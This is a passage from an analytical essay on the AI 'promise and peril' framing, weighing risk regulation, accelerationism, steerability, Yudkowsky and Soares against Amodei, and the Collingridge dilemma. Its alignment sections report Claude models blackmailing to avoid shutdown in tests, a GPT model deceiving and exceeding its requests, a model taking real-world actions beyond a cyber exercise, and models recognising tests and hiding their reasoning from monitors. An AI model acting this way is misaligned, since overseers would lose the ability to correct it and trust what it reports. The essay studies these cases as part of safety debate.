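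The framing is hardest to apply when AI causes harm by working as intended, such as the job losses that even responsible use can cause. If a firm replaces its bookkeepers with cheaper software, its savings come from the wages they lose, so no change to the software could remove the loss and keep the savings. A government could tax the gains and use the money to support or retrain the bookkeepers. This would partly separate the benefit from the harm, but through redistribution, which people rarely mean when they talk about AI safeguards.

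*AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (Rehak, 2025) gives two more examples of this kind. AI can reduce the energy that data centres use for cooling, but cheaper cooling can make additional data centres profitable, so total energy use may still rise. The second example is an automated credit system that judges applicants by income. If the system is mathematically correct, it reproduces the pay gap between men and women, but if the designers correct for the gap, its predictions become less accurate. Even with better engineering, they would have to choose between accuracy and correcting for the gap.

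### A worked example with invented numbers

Separability is therefore a matter of degree, and a simple calculation shows how much the degree matters. Its numbers are invented and its units are arbitrary.

Suppose that building an AI system brings a benefit of 100 and a 10 percent chance of losing 1,000. The expected loss is 100, so the expected net value is zero, the same as not building it. Now suppose that safeguards reduce the benefit by 10 and halve the risk to 5 percent. The expected loss falls to 50, and the expected net value rises to 100 − 10 − 50 = 40. The promise-and-peril framing is most persuasive in cases like this, where building with safeguards is better than both building without them and not building at all.

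The result depends on the safeguards leaving the benefit almost intact. If the benefit and the risk both start at 100, and halving the risk means giving up half the benefit, the net value is 50 − 50 = 0, the same as without safeguards. Safeguards that cost 10 and halve the risk are worth having as long as they also destroy less than 40 percent of the benefit. A person can therefore accept the framing without believing that safety requires no sacrifice, so the framing is more robust than some of its supporters make it sound.

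The calculation also shows that people can agree about the size of the benefit, the size of the loss and the quality of the safeguards, and still want opposite policies because they disagree about how likely the loss would be without safeguards. Only that likelihood differs between the rows of the table, and the safeguards halve it in every row.

| Chance of losing 1,000 | Build without safeguards | Build with safeguards | Do not build |
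|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 85 | 0 |
| 10% | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| 20% | −100 | −10 | 0 |

At a 1 percent probability of harm, the safeguards cause more loss than they prevent, and the accelerationist is right. At 10 percent, the best choice is to build with safeguards. At 20 percent, the safeguards prevent more expected loss than in any other row, but not building is better still. So even if safeguards prevent more loss than they cause, it does not follow that anyone should build the system. Nobody knows the probabilities of the most serious harms, and estimates vary far more widely than the probabilities in this table.

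Subtracting total harms from total benefits does not show who gains and who loses. A positive result could mean that everyone is slightly better off, or that a company's shareholders have gained a great deal while other people have lost their homes. Economists sometimes defend such calculations by arguing that the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, but this does not help the losers unless somebody actually compensates them.

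The split also affects what developers do. Noam Kolt (2024) argued that organizations building AI are unlikely to bear the social cost of the harms they cause. If a company in the 10 percent case received the whole benefit but bore only a tenth of the loss, building would be worth 90 to the company without safeguards and 85 with them. It would rationally leave out safeguards worth 40 to society as a whole.

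Adding up benefits and harms also treats a permanent loss like one that people can recover from. After a large fraud or a network failure, people can repair the damage and change the rules. Human extinction, or a lasting dictatorship supported by AI, would allow no second attempt and would end the benefits of all later years. If a society runs a 10 percent risk of permanent loss each year, its chance of avoiding one for ten years is only about 35 percent. Halving the annual risk raises that to about 60 percent, a large improvement that still leaves about a 40 percent chance of permanent loss. For dangers of this kind, a positive expected value in any one year is a poor reason for confidence.

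### When a capability becomes a benefit

One objection to claim 1, that AI's benefits are large, is that diagnosing a simulated patient helps nobody. EconoTimes points out that Microsoft's study did not establish the quality of treatment or patients' outcomes, and compared the system with individual physicians, not teams of specialists. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which patients would interact with the system, but has given no start date.

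A study from April 2026 came closer to real practice. Researchers from Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel tested an OpenAI model partly on actual emergency cases, grading its diagnoses at three points from triage to hospital admission. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that the model matched and often outperformed doctors. However, the hospital had already treated these patients, so the results can't show whether anyone would have recovered sooner with its help. A correct diagnosis does little good if the doctor ignores it, the patient already has the right treatment, or no treatment exists.

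Supporters of the framing can reply that the evidence of harm has the same weakness. Zero Energy was also a simulation, and the AI Security Institute did not show that either model had damaged a real company. Anyone who gives the diagnoses less weight because they come from a test should do much the same for the break-in. This reply is fair, and even if both results are given less weight, there is still good reason to expect large benefits and large harms.

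Harms from misuse may arrive sooner than benefits of similar size. A hospital has to test a diagnostic system, connect it to its records, train its staff and settle who is liable for mistakes, and patients benefit only if most of this goes well. A criminal group doesn't need a regulator's approval and can keep trying after repeated failures. Defenders can use the same models to find and fix vulnerabilities first, which should help organisations with security staff but may do little for others.

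### What risk regulation takes for granted

The legal scholar Margot Kaminski objects more to the kind of policy that results from weighing AI's benefits against its harms than to the estimates of either. Governments that want to keep the benefits and limit the harms usually turn to risk regulation, in which developers or agencies assess risks and reduce them to an acceptable level. In a paper for Lawfare, *The Developing Law of AI Regulation*, she granted that this approach suits AI in several ways. AI harms tend to be systemic and large-scale, their causes are hard to prove in court, and some have not happened yet, so suing after an injury may give people little protection.

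But risk regulation also brings what Kaminski calls "policy baggage", problems already familiar from other fields. She calls using it a "significant normative choice" because it presumes that the technology will be adopted. Regulators then discuss how to adjust the technology and seldom ask whether anyone should use it for the purpose in question. In the worked example, they would compare the two columns for building and leave out the third.

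In *Regulating the Risks of AI*, Kaminski (2022) also criticizes how risk regulation treats harms that are contested or hard to quantify. For example, the humiliation of being refused a benefit by a system and finding no one who can explain why is much harder to measure than the number of wrong diagnoses at a hospital. An official who leaves out such a harm because nobody can measure it is in effect setting it at zero. Kaminski adds that risk regulation offers few ways for the public or affected groups to take part, so the people most likely to notice the missing harms may have no chance to point them out.

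Both problems can be avoided. Regulators can include the option of not building a system. The European Union's AI Act, for example, prohibits certain uses of AI, including some forms of social scoring. Regulators can also describe a harm in words when they have no number for it, and let elected politicians decide how much it matters. Kaminski's suggestions include conditional licensing, liability and design mandates, which she treats as neglected tools within risk regulation. With a licence, a developer would have to meet conditions before using a system rather than after someone had complained.

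Her criticism therefore applies mainly to how governments apply the framing. It still weakens the case for the framing as people commonly use it, because "secure the benefits and limit the harms" presupposes a decision to build. A speaker who wants to leave that decision open has to say so.

### Utopia, catastrophe and present power

Rehak, a researcher at the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, argues that talk of AI as a coming utopia or catastrophe distracts people from who controls it now. Companies and governments design and use AI for their own purposes, but in the dramatic accounts "AI" itself seems to do everything. On jobs, he writes that AI doesn't take anyone's work away, because managers decide whether automating a task is profitable, and laws and economic conditions influence that decision. If people think of AI as a force of nature, the companies that sell it benefit, and so do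 employers whose frightened workers accept lower pay.

He wants the debate to focus on harms already under way, such as exploitative data work in poorer countries, personalized surveillance, fraud, military uses and the growing power of a few large companies. He compares large AI systems to nuclear power because only wealthy organizations can build and run them, while everyone else rents access. On this view, the main political question is who makes the decisions, and adding up benefits and harms for society as a whole tends to hide that question.

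Some of Rehak's argument depends on outdated claims about AI. He describes all existing systems as specialized for a narrow domain and language models as statistical recombiners of text, and on that basis he expects neither salvation nor extinction from AI. That description fits poorly with models that, given a high-level goal, devised a new attack on a hardened network. His prediction that catastrophe will not happen is therefore weak, and a government that relied on it could neglect a serious danger.

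The argument about power doesn't depend on those claims, and it gets stronger as AI becomes more capable. For example, OpenAI vets users to restrict access to the most dangerous version of GPT-6.2 Astra. This probably reduces misuse, but it also lets a private company decide which security teams get the best tools. Keeping the benefits and limiting the harms in this way gives more power to whoever controls access. Supporters of the framing can answer that harm from concentrated power is itself a peril and belongs in the assessment. That is right in principle, and the Biden order did mention stifled competition and disempowered workers. But including that harm doesn't settle who decides what counts as a harm, and the word "society" in the framing makes that question easy to overlook.

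### The cost of waiting

Accelerationists make the opposite complaint, that people who weigh benefits against harms are too ready to slow AI down. Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022) criticizes the precautionary principle, under which regulators act against possible harms even when the causes are unclear and the harms may never occur. Under this principle, a new technology is "guilty until proven innocent". Kaminski thinks regulators presume too easily that AI should be adopted, while this critic fears they will presume it is dangerous. These presumptions matter because they may decide the outcome when nobody can estimate the risk well.

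The most serious version of the complaint, which Andreessen made in his manifesto, is that delay kills people. If AI will help doctors cure a disease, everyone who dies of it during an avoidable delay is a victim of the delay. These victims are easy to overlook because nobody can identify them, as they could a patient killed by a faulty system. Officials will usually be blamed only for the deaths that faulty systems cause, so they have reason to be too cautious. This is a good argument, and anyone who supports a safeguard that causes delay should count the deaths that result from it.

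Delaying AI may still be justified even after counting the lives lost by waiting. Suppose, with another invented figure, that AI would save a million lives a year, so a one-year delay would lose a million lives. With about 8 billion people alive, the delay would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than one in 8,000. Accelerationists can object that the same arithmetic would justify delaying almost anything, since nobody can rule out tiny risks, and that delay alone makes nothing safer. Both objections are correct, so supporters of a delay have to show that the danger is real and that someone will use the time to reduce it.

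The effect of a delay also depends on what is delayed. Slowing the development of the most powerful future models would not stop hospitals from using a diagnostic system that already exists. Microsoft's planned hospital study will delay wider use of MAI-DxO. If the system works as well as it did in simulation, some patients may die during the wait, but if it has a flaw that the simulation missed, the study may save others. Medical regulators routinely accept this tradeoff. Andreessen does not allow for it when he claims that "any deceleration" causes deaths, and his claim holds only if the systems that people rush into use work.

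Skipping a safeguard can also delay a technology longer than the safeguard would have. If the Three Mile Island accident ended the growth of American nuclear power, as Poberejsky and Gex assume in their estimate of avoidable deaths, then a safeguard that prevented the accident could have saved many lives, even if it had delayed every reactor by a year.

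## Whether AI can be steered

The worked example assumed that somebody could choose between building with safeguards, building without them and not building. Claim 4 says that people really have such choices. The metaphor of steering makes this sound like a single ability, as if AI were a car with one wheel, but speakers use it for at least four things:

- choosing what a model is like, for instance by training it to be honest and to stop when a person tells it to (this is alignment)
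- choosing its uses, as the European Union did when it banned some forms of social scoring, and as OpenAI does when it vets users
- choosing the pace, by slowing some of the work so that safety research or public institutions can catch up
- choosing not to build something at all, as Truman hoped governments would do with the bomb

A society could be good at one kind of steering and bad at another. Legislators can ban a use of AI without knowing how to make a model honest, and a company can train an honest model that its customers then use to spy on their staff. Yet people often treat evidence that one kind of steering works as evidence that another does.

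OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, invites this mistake. Ray reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what people asked of it without checking back. The model was supposed to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), which summarizes a *Wall Street Journal* report.

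The cancellation is good evidence that a company can test a model, dislike what it finds and keep the model from customers, even at some commercial cost. But it is evidence against OpenAI being able to reliably choose what its models are like, since the company had presumably tried to train this one not to deceive people. It also isn't a case of choosing not to build, since the model already existed, staff could in principle still use it internally, and OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra.

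The same mistake occurs in pessimistic arguments. Kurzweil observed that no single government could end nanotechnology, and concluded that nobody could stop it. Others argue that because a halt is impossible, rules about uses are pointless too. This doesn't follow, since governments set speed limits without stopping the spread of cars.

### Determinism and social construction

Many of these arguments reflect a disagreement about technology in general. The economist Robert Heilbroner's 1967 essay *Do Machines Make History?* sets out some of the best evidence for a version of technological determinism, the view Kurzweil came close to. Inventors working separately often invent the same thing at about the same time, and inventions tend to come in a certain order because each depends on earlier ones. AI fits this pattern fairly well, with rival companies releasing similar models within months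 of each other.

If the determinists are right, people can't steer the course of AI. They could still prepare for where it is going, and perhaps compensate those it hurts, but a speech about choosing between promise and peril would offer comfort by describing a choice they don't have.

The main rival view is the social construction of technology, which the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker proposed in 1984. Their best-known example is the bicycle. The fashionable model of the 1870s had an enormous front wheel, and athletic young men liked it because it was fast and took nerve to ride. Many women and older men thought it was dangerous because it threw people over the handlebars. Pinch and Bijker argued that there was no neutral fact about whether this bicycle "worked", because different groups wanted different things from it. Even the air-filled tyre, which now looks like an obvious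 improvement, was introduced to reduce vibration. Sporting riders laughed at it until cyclists who used it started winning races. The argument ended and the design settled once most groups thought their problem was solved.

Social constructionists therefore expect technology to be open to influence, but their account doesn't fit the image of a driver at a wheel either. Many groups shape a technology and want different things from it, often without intending any overall result, and the important choices may look like minor design decisions at the time. Companies turned language models, which at first only continued a piece of text, into chat assistants and then into agents that act on their own. Each step settled a good deal about what AI is for, and no legislature voted on any of them. The political theorist Langdon Winner complained that this approach follows the groups that helped shape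 a technology and overlooks people who never had a say. DAIR makes a similar complaint about AI.

Some of what an AI model does was not inevitable, but no engineer, customer or regulator chose it either. Neither Heilbroner nor his critics accounted for this, because they were writing about machines that their makers understood.

### Yudkowsky and Soares's argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, build their case on that fact in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They think that a superintelligence that shared human aims would bring enormous benefits, so they accept the promise. Their argument is that nobody is close to knowing how to make one:

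1. Developers grow AI systems more than they design them. Training adjusts billions of numbers, over and over, until the system's outputs score well. Engineers understand the procedure that does the adjusting, but not most of what the numbers end up doing, so they cannot look up a model's aims and correct them as they would correct a line of code.
2. Training a system to succeed at hard tasks makes it act as though it wants things, because getting past obstacles is a large part of succeeding.
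3. What it ends up wanting will differ from what its developers had in mind. Natural selection shaped people to eat nourishing food and have children, and people invented artificial sweeteners and contraception.
4. Hardly any of the things it might want would leave room for people. It would not have to hate anyone. It would have uses for the land, energy and materials that people live on, and it would have reason to stop people from switching it off or building a rival.
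5. If a superintelligence came into conflict with humanity, it would win. Nobody can say how, but a beginner can also be sure of losing to a chess program without being able to predict its moves.
6. Developers get only one attempt. They can study the failures of weak systems and try again, but their methods have to work the first time on a system powerful enough to prevent correction, and no earlier test quite reproduces that situation.

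Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like present methods, and that governments should ban it by treaty. They are about as pessimistic as anyone can be about choosing what such a system is like, but to see any point in writing their book, they must reject determinism and believe that people can choose not to build it.

The comparison with natural selection is open to dispute, because AI developers inspect a model's internals, choose its training data and run experiments to see what it does in new situations, and natural selection involves nothing similar. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that developers still select mostly on outward behaviour, as natural selection did, and that a system can behave well in training for many different reasons.

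Their certainty is harder to defend. If someone thought each of the six premises was 80 percent likely and independent of the others, the chance that all six hold would be only about 26 percent. Yudkowsky has warned against such calculations because a person can make almost anything look improbable by dividing it into enough steps and doubting each a little. He has a point, especially since these premises are not independent. If a system wants strange things and is far smarter than people, several of the other premises become more likely together. But the book's title is justified only if extinction is nearly certain. Its policy is easier to justify, because even a 26 percent chance of extinction would be an excellent reason for a treaty.

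### Amodei's reply

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, answered pessimists of this kind in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 20,000-word essay published in January 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than for its warnings. Amodei concedes much to the pessimists. He too describes training as closer to growing something than to building it, and he agrees that AI systems with the wrong aims could endanger humanity. But he denies that anyone can show from first principles that they will.

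According to Amodei, pessimists reason that power helps with nearly every task, so a model trained on a great many tasks will learn to seek power in general. He thinks they have mistaken a loose argument about incentives for a proof. In particular, he says they assume that a model will be "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal". The models his researchers study are messier. A model first learns from a vast amount of human writing, where it picks up a range of humanlike motivations, or "personas". Later training strengthens some of them and weakens others.

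This could lead a model to imitate the rebellious machines of science fiction, or to reason from a moral principle to a monstrous conclusion. But it also gives developers something humanlike to work with. Amodei recommends training models on a written account of good character, examining their internal workings, monitoring them, publishing what goes wrong, and passing laws, starting with transparency requirements.

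Yudkowsky replied that the number of goals makes no difference. An AI with the goal of making both paperclips and staples would still turn all the available metal into one or the other. If it had a hundred goals, with returns that diminished at different rates, almost everything would go to the goal whose returns diminished most slowly. Other critics added that power is useful to a system with many goals or unsettled ones, and that a messy psychology might result from limitations that more capable systems outgrow. They also objected that Amodei discusses AI at about the level of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and says little about what those geniuses would build next.

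The reply about staples works against the claim that messiness is reassuring in itself, but less well against the idea that some of the messy motivations concern people. An AI that wanted ninety-nine strange things and also cared about human beings, in a way they would recognize, might leave them a lot. So might one that refused to use certain means, whatever it wanted. The disagreement then comes down to whether a decent character absorbed from human writing will survive once a model becomes much more capable and gets much more training aimed at results. Amodei thinks it might, with work, and Yudkowsky thinks it almost certainly won't.

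### What alignment training can do so far

Some evidence comes from Anthropic's attempts to stop its Claude 4 models from resorting to blackmail. In tests set in a fictional office, the models sometimes threatened to reveal an engineer's affair to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this mainly to a gap in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat, while the tests had the models acting on their own with tools such as email. The researchers think that, without relevant safety training, a model treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and did what AIs in such stories do. Models behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which supports both this explanation and what Amodei says about personas.

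The researchers then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples and measured how often it misbehaved in three tests, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. They measured the amount of text in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| Additional training | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 30 million tokens of resisting similar temptations | 15% |
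| A similar amount, with ethical reasons for resisting | about 3% |
| About 85 million tokens of the same kind | about 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | about 1% |
| The same kind of advice, without a final rewrite to fit Anthropic's principles | 19% |

Yudkowsky and Soares could cite the fall from 22 to 15 percent, since the model learned rather little from about ten thousand examples of the right behaviour in situations much like the tests. Training on conversations in which the model only advised a user facing a dilemma had much more encouraging results. The model behaved better when it faced dilemmas itself, and it did better in a broader audit that the researchers had not trained it for. In another experiment, training on documents about Anthropic's principles and stories about AIs behaving well cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent.

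A good test score can still mislead. Anthropic trained its released model Claude Sonnet 4.5 on cases resembling the tests, and its rate of blackmail fell almost to zero. In unfamiliar situations, however, it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. The model had also learned to recognize when it was being tested. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that a misalignment score rose from 0 to roughly 8 percent once researchers partly suppressed that recognition. The training may well have done some good, since 8 percent is still lower than 22 percent, but anyone who relied on the score of zero would have been wrong about the model's character.

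Kutasov and colleagues also found that the improvement lasted through reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model gets rewards for results, and that the two kinds of training strengthened each other's effects. However, they used a small model and practice tasks that rewarded harmless behaviour. The pessimists worry about the far larger amount of training that rewards a model for finishing difficult work, where it may earn rewards by cheating. The researchers acknowledge that their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its training encouraged cheating, and they call the alignment of superintelligent AI "still an unsolved problem".

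By December 2026, Anthropic's own staff sounded no more confident. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also warned that models are getting harder to monitor. Developers catch a good deal of misbehaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than that of the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

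This is consistent with the earlier findings. Kutasov and colleagues also found that most of the obvious methods generalize badly and a few work surprisingly well, though they could not fully explain why. The final rewrite of the advice accounted for the difference between 19 percent and about 1 percent, which nobody could have known without trying it. So developers can influence what a model is like, often strongly, but they do it by trial and error, as one would expect if they grow their systems. This is a reasonable way to make progress as long as the errors are survivable.

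AI may speed up the trials. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search the literature, propose training methods and test them on ten known failures, including deception and flattery. The agents' best methods reduced all ten, worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and beat the methods that 28 experienced researchers devised when given up to eight hours. But all ten failures already had public benchmarks, so the agents could measure whether a method worked. Chen and colleagues chose the failures partly for that reason, and contrast them with tasks on which a flawed human judge might miss an AI researcher's mistakes. Dealing with a superintelligence that hides its aims would be a task of the second kind, and much harder.

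Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic who posts as evhub, considers most current models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones (*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, evhub, 2025). These views are consistent, and the evidence above supports the combination quite well. Together, they mean that each well-behaved new model is only weak evidence about the case that Yudkowsky and Soares describe.

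### What outsiders could confirm

A model may behave differently outside laboratory tests than it does in them. In August 2026, the AI Security Institute reported on a test in which it asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had left the model connected to the internet, and Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, about one in five, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). This happened even though Anthropic had put a great deal of effort into its models' character.

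Later that month, Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026), a long assessment of the dangers from its own models. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that the company had raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The report rests on a series of separate claims. Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have a severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. If they did, it thinks its other protections would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The company lists as limitations that models may recognize tests more often than it believes, and that dangerous abilities or tendencies may appear suddenly as models grow.

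Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed that part of the assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

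The review was fairly light. It was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the assessment, and the company could veto it. Anthropic removed nothing, and the conclusions are unflattering, so the veto probably did not soften them much. For claim 4, the reviewers' reasoning matters more than their verdict. If a model is safe because it is weak, its safety will disappear as models improve, and is little evidence of whether developers can choose what a strong model is like.

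There is better evidence that companies can choose their pace, at least for a while. Cotra noted in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that, after a series of incidents in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some reinforcement learning to improve safety. She doubted that anyone could yet say how much slowing is enough. The field has no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and when a model scores well on an alignment benchmark, it is hard to tell whether training has taught it to game the benchmark. A company can therefore slow down without knowing what result would justify speeding up again. Whether it can keep going slowly while its rivals do not is a separate problem, more about competition than technology.

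### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think it is a mistake to look for control in what developers build into a model, as the discussion so far has done. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they describe AI as "a tool that we can and should remain in control of", and argue that this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. By "normal" they mean that AI will spread through society as electricity and the internet did, and that people will control it largely by familiar means. They don't mean that AI is unimportant.

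Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on separating three things that happen at different speeds. Researchers invent new methods, companies turn the methods into products, and people and organizations adopt the products and change how they work. Only the last transforms an economy, and they expect it to take decades. The history of electricity supports their view. The economic historian Paul David showed that American factories took about forty years to get much benefit from it. Owners at first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and left everything else where it was. The big gains came only when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building.

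If AI spreads that slowly, institutions will have time to notice and respond to problems. Narayanan and Kapoor expect supervising AI to become a growing part of people's jobs. They reject technological determinism, especially the idea that AI itself will decide its future, and they consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent. For catastrophic risks, they recommend research to reduce uncertainty and resilience, which means making society better able to absorb harm and recover. They also warn that drastic measures against an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

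On this view, the promise-and-peril framing misleads by suggesting one decisive turn. Societies steered electricity gradually, as inspectors wrote wiring codes, courts decided who was liable for fires, and engineers invented better fuses. All of them made mistakes that somebody corrected later. This is close to the bicycle story, and it is probably a better description than the wheel metaphor of how societies have handled most technologies.

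The institute's test with Claude Mythos 5 also partly supports it. The institute made a simple fix by no longer leaving internet access on by default in its cybersecurity tests. It could make the next test safer without solving the alignment problem. But it made the change after real people had been affected, which is tolerable only when the harm is limited. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that the cases worth worrying about are those in which nobody can change the procedure afterwards.

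By late 2026, the claim of slow diffusion fits medicine well but cyberattacks badly. Microsoft still has to run its hospital study, and hospitals would then need further years to adopt a system like MAI-DxO widely. In cybersecurity, a model completed the AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a weakly defended network for the first time in April, and two other models had broken into Zero Energy by December. Criminals can use such abilities without anyone's approval.

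The barriers that slow AI adoption elsewhere, such as liability, licensing and staff who distrust the product, are weak inside AI companies, which make the tool, use it and judge the results themselves. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Amodei wrote in January that AI might be only one or two years from building its own successor without human help. He has been bolder than most forecasters, but even a weaker version of this would matter, because slow adoption in hospitals and law firms doesn't slow the development of new models if that work happens inside a few companies that have fully adopted AI.

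Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that even if invention speeds up, each new method still has to be built into products and adopted before it changes much. That is largely right for benefits, but it is right for harms only when they depend on wide adoption, as job losses do. A model that breaks into networks, or acts against its developers inside their own company, can do damage before anyone has adopted it.

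The two writers have since narrowed the disagreement somewhat. In late 2025 they published a joint essay with some of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly automates its own development. They agreed that alignment is unsolved and that AI able to do practically everything as well as people would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon, though they still doubted it would. Their case against drastic measures therefore now depends much more on a forecast about AI capabilities than on the history of electricity, and that forecast has become harder to defend since they made it.

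Governments could make a serious mistake in either direction. If AI is a normal technology and they halt it, they lose its benefits and perhaps hand control of it to whoever enforces the halt. If it is not normal and they rely on resilience, recovery may be impossible. Narayanan and Kapoor want to spend heavily on reducing the uncertainty first, and so does Cotra, who expects considerably more danger than they do. Both proposals can go ahead before anyone settles whether AI can be steered, but they assume that companies will let outsiders examine the evidence.

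## Acting in time

Narayanan and Kapoor expect institutions to have decades to adapt to AI, while Yudkowsky and Soares fear that the first serious failure could be the last. People who use the promise-and-peril framing usually take a position between these two and say there is still time to act, but not much (claim 5). In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave a reason to doubt that such a period exists.

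To avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know about them and be able to change the technology, as Croy explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996). Collingridge argued that people rarely have the knowledge and the power at the same time. While a technology is new, they could change it easily but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so, which is the information problem. The power problem comes later, because "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". His example was the car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed the design and use of cars, but nobody could predict the smog or the damage from leaded petrol. Decades later everyone could see the harms, but whole economies depended on cars. Collingridge called this entrenchment. Other technologies adapt to the one that people want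 to change, so changing it means changing them too.

The Collingridge dilemma casts doubt on the idea of a window for action, which opens when people know enough to write a good rule and closes when the rule has become too difficult to impose. If technologies usually become entrenched before people know enough to regulate them well, there is usually no such window. In that case, a politician who says that time is short is asking people to act before they know what to do.

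Edward Parson, an environmental lawyer, argues in *Social Control of Technological Risks* (2016) that experience refutes the extreme form of the dilemma. Governments let millions of dirty cars onto the roads but later made manufacturers clean them up. New technologies often cause harm in familiar ways. Exhaust from a new engine, for example, follows the same chemistry as exhaust from an old one. In aviation and nuclear power, engineers built in several layers of protection without understanding every way the system could fail. But Parson adds that acting late works only if the damage is neither sudden nor irreversible. He also puts AI in his hardest group, technologies so loosely defined that one name covers many activities with different risks. Rules on hiring software and on superintelligence would have different windows, if they have any, so "the window for AI" may not refer to anything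 in particular.

### A rule on AI agents, early and late

Suppose that in early 2023, legislators worried about AI agents require a person to approve every action an AI system takes outside a chat. Hardly any business uses agents yet, so the rule burdens almost no one at first. Three years later, an agent may take hundreds of steps to finish one piece of software. The employee who has to approve them either reads every request, which makes the agent too slow to be useful, or clicks "yes" without reading. The rule also treats an agent that orders groceries as strictly as one with access to a power grid. And it does nothing about the risk that agents will give large technology platforms still more power over their users, which the philosopher Seth Lazar predicts in *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

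Now suppose the legislators wait until agents pay invoices, answer customers and maintain software across the economy. By then, let's say, accidents have shown that most of the damage comes from agents with far more access than their tasks require. The legislators can write a much better rule, which limits each agent to the files and accounts it needs. But companies have built their systems around agents with broad access, and the people who used to do the work have left. When the companies ask for exemptions and a five-year delay, they can truthfully say that compliance would interrupt payrolls. Companies could have complied with the same rule easily in 2023, but nobody knew then that it was needed.

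Collingridge gave up on prediction but not on control. He advised people to make decisions that are easy to correct, or "corrigible". People can discover a mistake in such a decision quickly and cheaply, and it does little damage before they correct it. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, list related advice from his work, such as keeping several technical options open and avoiding projects with long lead times, heavy investment and specialized infrastructure. In the example, the legislators of 2023 could have required companies to log what their agents do, report accidents and keep some way of doing essential work without the agents. Those measures would help with most harms, including ones nobody foresaw. The legislators could also have set the law to expire after three years unless renewed.

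Croy objects that corrigibility costs money, and that nobody can tell how much to spend on it without some ability to predict. As an invented example, suppose that keeping staff who can take over from the agents costs a company 2 units a year and saves it 20 in a year when it has to withdraw them. The precaution then pays only if the yearly chance of a withdrawal is above 10 percent, which the company would have to estimate. Collingridge thought such early estimates were impossible, but Croy thinks knowledge comes by degrees. Nobody could foresee the effects of the car in 1908, whereas people in 1990 could forecast a good deal about the electric car. Croy would therefore develop some correctable options without requiring every option to be correctable.

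That amendment is sensible, and it helps with AI agents. Legislators in 2023 could not have predicted particular accidents, but they knew the risks of giving an employee access to too many systems.

Collingridge's advice also applies to the decision to do nothing. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the finished model), nobody can recall the copies, whereas a government that delays publication by a year can still change its mind. The preference for correctable decisions may therefore favour a restriction when a mistake could be permanent, even though it usually sounds like advice to go ahead and adjust later.

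### Two kinds of closing window

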